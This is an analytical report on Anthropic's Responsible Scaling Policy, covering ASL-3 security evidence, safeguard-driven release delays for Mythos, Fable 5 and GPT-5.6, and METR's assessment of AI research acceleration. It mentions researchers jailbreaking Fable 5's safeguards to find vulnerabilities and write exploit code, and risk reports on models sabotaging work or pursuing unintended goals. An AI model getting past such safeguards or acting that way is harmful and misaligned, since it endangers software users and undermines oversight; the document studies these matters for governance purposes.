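There is less public evidence about security, and most of it concerns what Anthropic set up rather than how well it worked. Only the staffing requirement includes a number. In its activation report, Anthropic considered it met, but its staffing figure of 5.2% was barely within the expected 5–10%, and the company decided which jobs counted as "security-adjacent".

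To meet the audit requirement, Anthropic only had to "develop plans" for audits, so it could do this before anyone had audited the finished controls. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent checks of its threat analysis, tests of a sample of controls, and attacks by leading experts.

By May 2025, third parties had audited Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also held four certifications: SOC 2 Type 2, CSA STAR Level 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. These certifications also required audits, but they cover information security and AI management in general, and none certifies that a company can stop organised criminals from stealing model weights.

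Anthropic had not finished its work on outbound data limits and on exceptions to the controls, but this does not show that it failed to meet the standard, which does not specify these limits or require controls without exceptions. If Karnofsky is right that the company met the lower bar even without the data limits, it had some margin. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that implementing ASL-3 "did prove feasible". For security, this conclusion is most convincing for the standard as Anthropic amended it in May 2025.

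### Who could check?

People outside Anthropic could check its case for the misuse protections only from a redacted report. The report withholds all the evidence for two of the seven criteria in the Deployment Standard, those covering threat models and the protection of models on partners' platforms. There are good reasons not to publish a guide to the most dangerous attacks, but an outside expert could have examined the evidence in confidence.

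The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust were entitled to more information but depended on the company's staff to provide it. Lovely also questioned whether the Trust was keeping to its timetable. It was due to appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total. The annual outside review explicitly left out "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a safeguards report without judging whether the safeguards worked.

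Employees were probably in the best position to notice a problem. They could report suspected breaches anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had also approved the safeguards. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. Greenblatt pointed out that the insider amendment weakened this check. Security-minded employees can judge the company's defences by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but under version 2.2 it would not have been a breach of the policy if an engineer with access could do so easily.

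Outside checking has become somewhat easier since then. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an external review of its risk reports. The Trust had not used it for the August 2026 report, which disclosed the contractor problem. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should request a review next time, but credited Anthropic with revealing mistakes it could have kept to itself. He also argued that companies should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule when an event is about to test it.

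The insider amendment is a good example of the kind of change he had in mind. Anthropic could settle much of the dispute by publishing the date when it concluded that Opus 4 might need ASL-3, any interim measures it was using at the time, and the share of staff who could request access to the weights.

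## Have safeguards delayed other releases?

Claude Opus 4 launched without a visible delay, but one launch is weak evidence for a general rule. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a more capable model from the public for months because it did not think its safeguards were good enough. In July 2025 OpenAI had a launch much like that of Opus 4. The US government has also interrupted two releases, one after the model had gone on sale.

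### How long did Anthropic hold back Mythos?

Anthropic's longest known safeguard delay involved its Mythos-class models, which are more capable than its Opus models. On 21 October 2026, Amodei replied on X to criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He wrote that Anthropic first had these models in February but waited until June to release them to the public, after it had strengthened its safeguards against cyber misuse. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he added. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes the post and puts the delay at four months.

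Anthropic's own documents and news reports from the time give a more exact timeline:

- **24 February:** Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.
- **April:** It released the model to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.
- **28 May:** It announced "swift progress" on safeguards and planned a wide release within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).
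- **Early June:** It expanded Glasswing from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports.
- **9 June:** It released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with its cyber safeguards lifted.

From 24 February to 9 June is 105 days, or about three and a half months, so "four months" is slightly too long. Even 105 days probably overstates the delay, because the February version was early and Anthropic still had to finish and test the model. By April, Anthropic considered the model fit for outside partners and had published a full set of test results. The public waited about two months from then.

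If Anthropic began serious work on the cyber safeguards in February and would otherwise have put the model on sale in April, the lead time was about three and a half months, the warning time about a month and a half, and the release slip about two months. These figures are rough because Anthropic has not published when the work started or when it would have launched the model without the cyber concerns.

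There are two complications. Fable 5 was newer than Mythos Preview and cost less than half as much, so customers who waited got a better and cheaper model. Anthropic may also have been short of computing capacity. At launch, it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks and restore it when capacity allowed. Amodei did not give this as a reason for the delay, but a shortage would have reduced what Anthropic gave up by waiting.

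### Did the policy cause the Mythos delay?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of cybersecurity concerns, which the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy did not cover. In testing, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The company had assessed the model against the policy's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

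So Anthropic's longest safeguard delay came from a discretionary judgement. This is encouraging because it shows the company would give up revenue for safety when no written rule required it. But a discretionary delay has no published condition for ending it. In April Anthropic said only that it hoped to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and it then decided for itself when they met that standard.

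Amodei also had a reason to say the delay hurt Anthropic commercially, because he was defending the company's record against a critic. He listed the delay as one of nine decisions that he said had hurt the company's business but made AI safer. The dates support his basic account, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how much of its lead the company lost.

### Why were the cyber safeguards late?

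Anthropic had much less to build on for cyber safeguards than it did for biology. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, had no safeguards that blocked cyber misuse in real time. Nineteen days later, Anthropic's staff were using a model with what the company called "a striking leap in cyber capabilities".

The company then quickly extended the classifiers it already used for biological weapons. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on the problem by moving staff from other teams, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also made the new classifiers deliberately overcautious. When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, one of the interim measures the 2025 policy suggested.

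This partly shows how quickly Anthropic can prepare safeguards when it is in a hurry, which the ASL-3 preparation left unclear. ASL-3 took at least a year. The cyber classifiers took about three and a half months, but Anthropic already had the basic method and did not need to build a second set of security controls. The timing of the staff transfers also suggests that the delay was partly due to Anthropic's priorities. If Anthropic had doubled the team in March, it might have released the model earlier.

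The quick release limited what some users could do with Fable 5. At launch Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as possible, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Early data showed a switch to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, but some users were heavily affected. Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of biological weapons questions was enough, partly because Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, the weaker model. For biologists who wanted to use Fable 5 in ordinary research, the safeguards in effect delayed access beyond 9 June.

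The hurry did not obviously make the cyber safeguards weak. Outside testers in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

### OpenAI's first "High" classification

OpenAI has its own if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. This is close to CBRN-3, but doesn't cover nuclear or radiological threats. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it would not release a High model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It acknowledged that this could mean delaying the release, limiting who could use the model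 or turning off features.

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Opus 4 launched, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI's reasoning was much like Anthropic's. It wrote in the system card that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" and several small improvements could together take a model past the High threshold.

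The test results were mixed:

- On ten hard biology questions that required extensive literature searches, ChatGPT agent got four right. OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.
- On 350 questions about virology experiments, it scored no higher than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40%.
- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it beat OpenAI's other models but scored below the median expert's 42%.
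- Seven outside experts thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

The classification required safeguards against misuse and theft. OpenAI trained the model to withhold detailed instructions, ran monitors that could block dangerous biology answers, and had human reviewers investigate suspicious accounts. It protected the weights with access controls and limits on outbound data, among other measures.

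OpenAI has not published when it started preparing. On 18 June 2025, 29 days before the launch, its executives warned that forthcoming models would reach the High level, as Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported. By then the company was already running early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models it considered below the threshold. It used these early versions to improve the technical systems and fix problems in its human review process. So at least an early form of the safeguards was running for more than four weeks before a model officially needed them.

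No public evidence suggests that the launch of ChatGPT agent was delayed, though, as with Opus 4, a short delay could have gone unnoticed. OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification and explained it in almost the same words. By then, the safeguards were already running.

Precautionary triggers may appear not to delay releases because companies prepare early, or because companies declare that a model might be over the line only when they have the safeguards to release it. ChatGPT agent provides some evidence for the second explanation. Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it performed at roughly the level of o3 on tasks that did not depend on gathering information from many sources, yet OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and had classified o3 as below High. OpenAI's argument that small steps accumulate is a reasonable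 answer, and o3 already had early versions of the safeguards. Still, a company that chooses when to declare a threshold met can avoid most visible delays.

### The government's order to withdraw Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose.

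The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing dangerous. Every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

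Most of the public evidence about this dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the bypass look minor. The directive contained no details of the government's concern, so it is hard to judge whether the order was justified.

On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after 19 days off the market. By then Anthropic had trained another classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Building it probably took only a small part of the 19 days, because Anthropic could already retrain and deploy a classifier within days in 2025. Reviewing the evidence and reaching an agreement with the government may well have taken longer.

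Earlier preparation by Anthropic would have done little to avoid this delay. Before launch, its staff, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. But Anthropic lacked an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model has to be withdrawn. It has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it lets people do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

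### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder intervention two weeks later, when two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An executive order from earlier in June had called for a voluntary system to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release, as Fortune (2026) reported, but agencies had not yet set it up.

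OpenAI agreed and started a limited preview on 26 June. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July. Most customers therefore waited 13 days.

No threshold in OpenAI's policy required the wait. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version stayed below the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

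However, OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, and it used the preview to check whether its safeguards blocked legitimate work. It might therefore have released GPT-5.6 in stages even without the government's request, in which case the request caused less than 13 days of delay.

### How the cases compare

The table also includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic delayed in February 2025 to finish testing rather than to build safeguards.

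| Release | Trigger | Warning time | Preparation | Delay to general release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Staff concern about biological weapons | Days | Almost a week of extra tests | Up to about a week | No reported limit |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | CBRN-3 not ruled out | Probably a year or more | 12 to 20 months | None visible | No reported limit |
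| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | "High" biology level not ruled out | At least 29 days | Start date unknown, early version already running on o3 | None visible | No reported limit |
| Mythos-class models, 2026 | Judgement about cyberattacks, outside the written policy | About 1.5 months | About 3.5 months | About 2 to 3.5 months | Continued, after a 24-hour review |
| Fable 5 withdrawal, June 2026 | Government order after a reported jailbreak | None | New classifier, time unknown | 19 days off the market | Foreign employees barred |
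| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | Unknown | Several weeks of safeguard testing before the preview | 13 days | No reported limit |

The biggest difference between the biology cases and Mythos is that the danger appeared more suddenly with Mythos. Biology scores had risen gradually over several models, and both companies warned publicly that a later model might cross the line. They had time to try out their safeguards on models that didn't need them. Anthropic saw early signs during training that Mythos Preview would be very capable, but it had only weeks to respond, and its most capable public model had no comparable cyber safeguard.

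The lack of a written threshold may also have mattered. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic built strong biological safeguards largely because the RSP committed it to them. The policy put no similar pressure on the cyber team, and it was the cyber safeguards that were late. This is only one comparison, and the sudden jump in ability could explain the delay by itself. Still, the comparison fits the argument that an explicit threshold can prevent a delay by making a company start earlier.

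Release dates also don't show the full effect of late safeguards, because a company can launch sooner by blocking more harmless requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5. If it had insisted on classifiers as precise as its biological ones, it would probably have released the model later and sent fewer researchers' questions to a weaker model.

Giving a limited group access to a model makes it easier for a company to delay the public release. While the public waited for a Mythos-class model, Anthropic supplied one to its Glasswing partners and released Opus 4.8 to everyone else. A smaller company with one main product might find it much harder to wait.

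These cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic had reason to publicise the Mythos delay as proof that it acts responsibly, and both companies had reason to complain about government delays. Companies have less incentive to reveal that a late classifier delayed a launch by ten days, so short delays could be more common than the table shows.

No voluntary delay is known to have kept a model from a company's own staff for long. Anthropic reported only one wait before internal use of Mythos Preview, a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems, which was its first review of this kind. Employees could then use the model, including for AI research, for three and a half months before the public could buy anything comparable. Of the interventions discussed here, only the Commerce Department's order explicitly barred some of a developer's own employees from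 using a model.

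## What do research automation triggers require, and what happened when one was met?

Withholding a model from the public does little to reduce the danger from AI that a company uses to build its own next models. Anthropic added a threshold for this danger to its policy in October 2024, because AI that speeds up AI development could improve faster than anyone could evaluate it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that the latest version of that threshold had been met. Unlike the ASL-3 trigger, this one did not require Anthropic to finish any new safeguard before training or releasing a model.

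### AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5

In March 2025 Anthropic split the original threshold in two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) defines AI R&D-4 as the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level ...", and AI R&D-5 as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning two years' worth of growth in effective compute within one year.

Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024. This is the product of yearly gains of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the initial training. Two years of growth at that rate is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. Anthropic would treat AI R&D-5 as crossed if it observed or projected a gain that large in a single year for the world's most capable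 model.

The numerical test was less precise than it looks. The 3-fold gain was an informal estimate, and squaring it to cover two years magnifies any error. Two years' growth would be about 550-fold if the true gain was 2-fold, and about 2,200-fold if it was 4-fold. The test also ignored the cause of the growth, so developers could in principle have triggered it by buying enough chips.

AI R&D-4 required Anthropic to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard and write a case about misalignment. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals that nobody intended, and explain how Anthropic had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The threshold did not require the ASL-3 protections against misuse by customers.

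Activating ASL-3 for Opus 4 therefore met the security requirement of AI R&D-4 in advance, at least under the standard as Anthropic had amended it that month. Anthropic had built the protections against theft because of concerns about biological weapons, but they would also count if a later model could do a junior researcher's job. Only the written case remained, which takes experts' time but little new infrastructure.

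AI R&D-5 was much more demanding. It required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might require more. Anthropic also expected to need another written case. The ASL-3 work was only a start, and Karnofsky doubted that Anthropic could reach that level soon without something close to a long pause.

### Why AI R&D-4 became hard to rule out

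Version 2.2 let Anthropic use a simpler checkpoint to rule out both thresholds. If a model could not independently complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic could assume the model was unable to automate research. Once a model could do such tasks, Anthropic had to test for the thresholds directly. Anthropic assessed Opus 4 before release and concluded it had reached neither threshold.

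Anthropic also did a trial run of the written case with Opus 4. In a pilot "sabotage risk report" on Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it argued that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, read the unredacted draft. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is dated 28 October, more than five months after Opus 4 went on sale.

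In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but acknowledged that it was increasingly difficult to be confident about this, a problem it had already noted with Opus 4.5. It now had to rely on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

*wunan's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses an Anthropic system card that described all the company's AI research tests as close to saturation, meaning they had become too easy for a high score to distinguish one model from another. The alternative was to ask employees for their impressions. Heavy users of the model reported a median twofold boost to their own work, and a mean of more than threefold. The thread casts doubt on these figures because METR had previously found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

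When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. The report on Opus 4.6 came out on 10 February 2026, five days after the model's release. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and a revised one it received on 3 March, and published its findings on 12 March.

This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold. By putting the security controls in place and writing the report, Anthropic had done most of what AI R&D-4 would have required, so it mattered less whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. But the report and the outside review both came out after the launch. METR published its review 35 days after customers began using the model, too late to influence the decision to release it.

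### How the commitment to delay ended

Two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would wait if the safeguards were late. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), no longer contains this general commitment. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

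Two kinds of document took over much of the old commitment's role, but neither automatically delays a release. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. The company may change the goals but says it will try not to lower them just because it cannot meet them. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from the company's models and explain whether the benefits justify it.

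The new policy is stricter than the old one in one respect. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Under the 2025 policy, the company's leaders only had to inform the board and the Trust of their decisions.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the research automation threshold:

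- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

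These conditions will rarely hold. Both depend on what rivals are doing with models they may not have released, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they are met. They also leave out what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but this leaves the decision to the company.

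### The acceleration threshold

The current policy has a single threshold for automated research. It covers AI that can replace large, top-tier research teams, or dramatically speed up their work, in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Examples of these fields include energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two ways.

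The first is substitution, which would require Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

The second is acceleration. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

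Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, as it did for AI R&D-5. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress does not necessarily double when one of its inputs does.

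Anthropic revised this definition twice in less than five months. In April 2026 it clarified that the definition refers to the pace of progress, not the productivity of researchers. In July it excluded cases where AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays the same or falls. This could happen if growth in computing power slowed and AI made up the difference. Anthropic excluded such cases because the trend might continue without speeding up. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

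The July change is reasonable given that aim, but under it a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the acceleration test, as long as its overall pace stayed flat. The timing also resembles that of the May 2025 amendment to the insider rule. The new definition took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the models in Anthropic's next Risk Report. However, Anthropic had less to gain from a late change this time, because meeting the threshold would probably not have stopped it from releasing anything.

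| | AI R&D-4 (2025) | AI R&D-5 (2025) | Automated research (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Replaces an entry-level researcher | Two years of average 2018–2024 growth in one year | Replaces all researchers, or doubles the pace of progress |
| Role of AI in the speed-up | Not part of the test | Not part of the numerical test | Must plausibly be substantial |
| Security against theft | ASL-3 | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on stronger security |
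| Written argument | Case on misalignment | Case on misalignment expected | Risk Report, with outside review |
| Delay if safeguards are late | Yes, unless interim measures are enough | Yes, unless interim measures are enough | Only in two situations involving competitors |

### What Anthropic must do once the threshold is met

The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do as a company at this level:

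- complete "moonshot" research projects on protecting its systems from the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings
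- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined
- report on all of this in its Risk Reports, with a review by at least one independent expert organisation.

The table of these plans gives no deadlines. It also separates them from Anthropic's more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone. Those recommendations now include protection against states, at roughly level 4 on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale, and controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. AI R&D-5 previously required protection against states, so the trigger now requires much less.

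The company had made progress on some of the work before it declared the threshold met. It had launched the moonshot projects by April 2026, though the policy calls for completing them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it met its goal for finding jailbreaks, almost three months ahead of schedule, but that goal applied only to the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. As with AI R&D-4, earlier work on weapons safeguards had covered part of a research automation requirement.

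The outside review is the firmest new obligation. Anthropic must arrange one if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer gets an almost complete copy, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and must be approved by the Trust. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days, but the policy does not require it to wait for them before using or releasing a model.

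Version 3.4 does not require people to approve AI systems' research decisions, and it does not limit how many AI agents may work on research or how much computing power they may use.

### The August report and the figure of 1.97

Signs of faster progress appeared months before the determination. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using in February 2026, was a big improvement on earlier models. Anthropic did not count this towards the threshold because it believed people had caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes the company attributing the gains it could identify to "human research, not AI assistance". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who were working with an older, weaker generation of models. It admitted this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

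This explanation may well be right, but it shows how much depends on the clause about causes. Outsiders can measure roughly how fast models improve, but they need access to the company's research to find out who or what was responsible.

In May, METR (2026) judged that the first Risk Report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

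Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, with a cut-off date of 15 July, and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

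The public version of the report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

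METR was right about this. None of these measurements is accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and the public wording left out the most important uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic's declaration came almost four months late.

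The word "expect" makes the August position harder to defend. A company whose central estimate is just below two, and whose AI is taking on more of its research, might expect to reach two soon. The policy does not specify how far ahead Anthropic should look, so the company could treat the same evidence as falling just short of the threshold in August and as meeting it in November.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

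METR published a second, larger study on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

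METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| METR's estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
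| Growth in index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion. To explain it, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

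METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it was very unsure. On that estimate, if the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it by about 20%, and AI would account for the rest. That is enough for the policy, which requires only that AI plausibly made a substantial contribution. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

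METR thought factors other than AI had probably contributed more to the acceleration in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's explanation that people were responsible for the jump to Mythos Preview. AI may have become the main cause of acceleration during 2026.

Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that these confidential details might help competitors move faster. The worry is legitimate, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the danger that the threshold is meant to limit. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions. It cautioned that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations and that both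 organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic's unreleased models were an important part of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The estimated speed-up was at least 1.5 times in a system card published about six weeks earlier and about 1.7 times in a later one, and it reached 1.9 times only with the newest internal models. An outside group that tested only released models could therefore have missed the change.

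METR's figures fit the policy's definition fairly well. The best estimate is close to double, AI is probably the main cause, and there is no obvious barrier to further acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The best counterargument is that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are only part of research.

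### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic announced its own position in its S-1, the registration document that companies must file before selling shares to the public in the United States. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the 2 November version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two publications followed three days later. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It specified that it was not relying on observations of current models.

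Under this wording, Anthropic could accept that the threshold was met without agreeing with Cotra that its existing models had already crossed it. The company had also acted before it had firm evidence when it activated ASL-3 as a precaution in 2025, but it did so then because it could not rule out a danger. In 2026 it expected the acceleration to happen.

The S-1 filing may also have affected the timing. The RSP is voluntary, but a company can face legal claims if its S-1 misleads investors about a serious risk. This gave Anthropic a strong reason to be frank in November that it did not have in August. METR's forthcoming reports were another such reason. The public record does not show which mattered more, or whether new internal results were decisive.

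Relying on future models makes it somewhat unclear what Anthropic now has to do. The outside review requirement applies to reports on a model that crosses the threshold. If no existing model has crossed it, Anthropic could argue the requirement does not apply yet. That would be a narrow reading, and inviting METR in suggests the company is willing to do more than it has to.

The determination would probably have had larger consequences under the 2025 policy. If it had counted as AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have needed security against states. Without that security, the company would have had to find equally good interim measures, stop training more capable models, or lower the requirement on the grounds that competitors were doing the same. The determination might not have counted, because AI R&D-5 used the world's most capable model and the average pace of 2018 to 2024 as its yardsticks, while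 METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's own pace in 2024 and 2025.

### What changed after the determination

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). At the same time, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. These were the most visible changes, and both were voluntary, because neither of the situations in which the policy promises a delay clearly applied.

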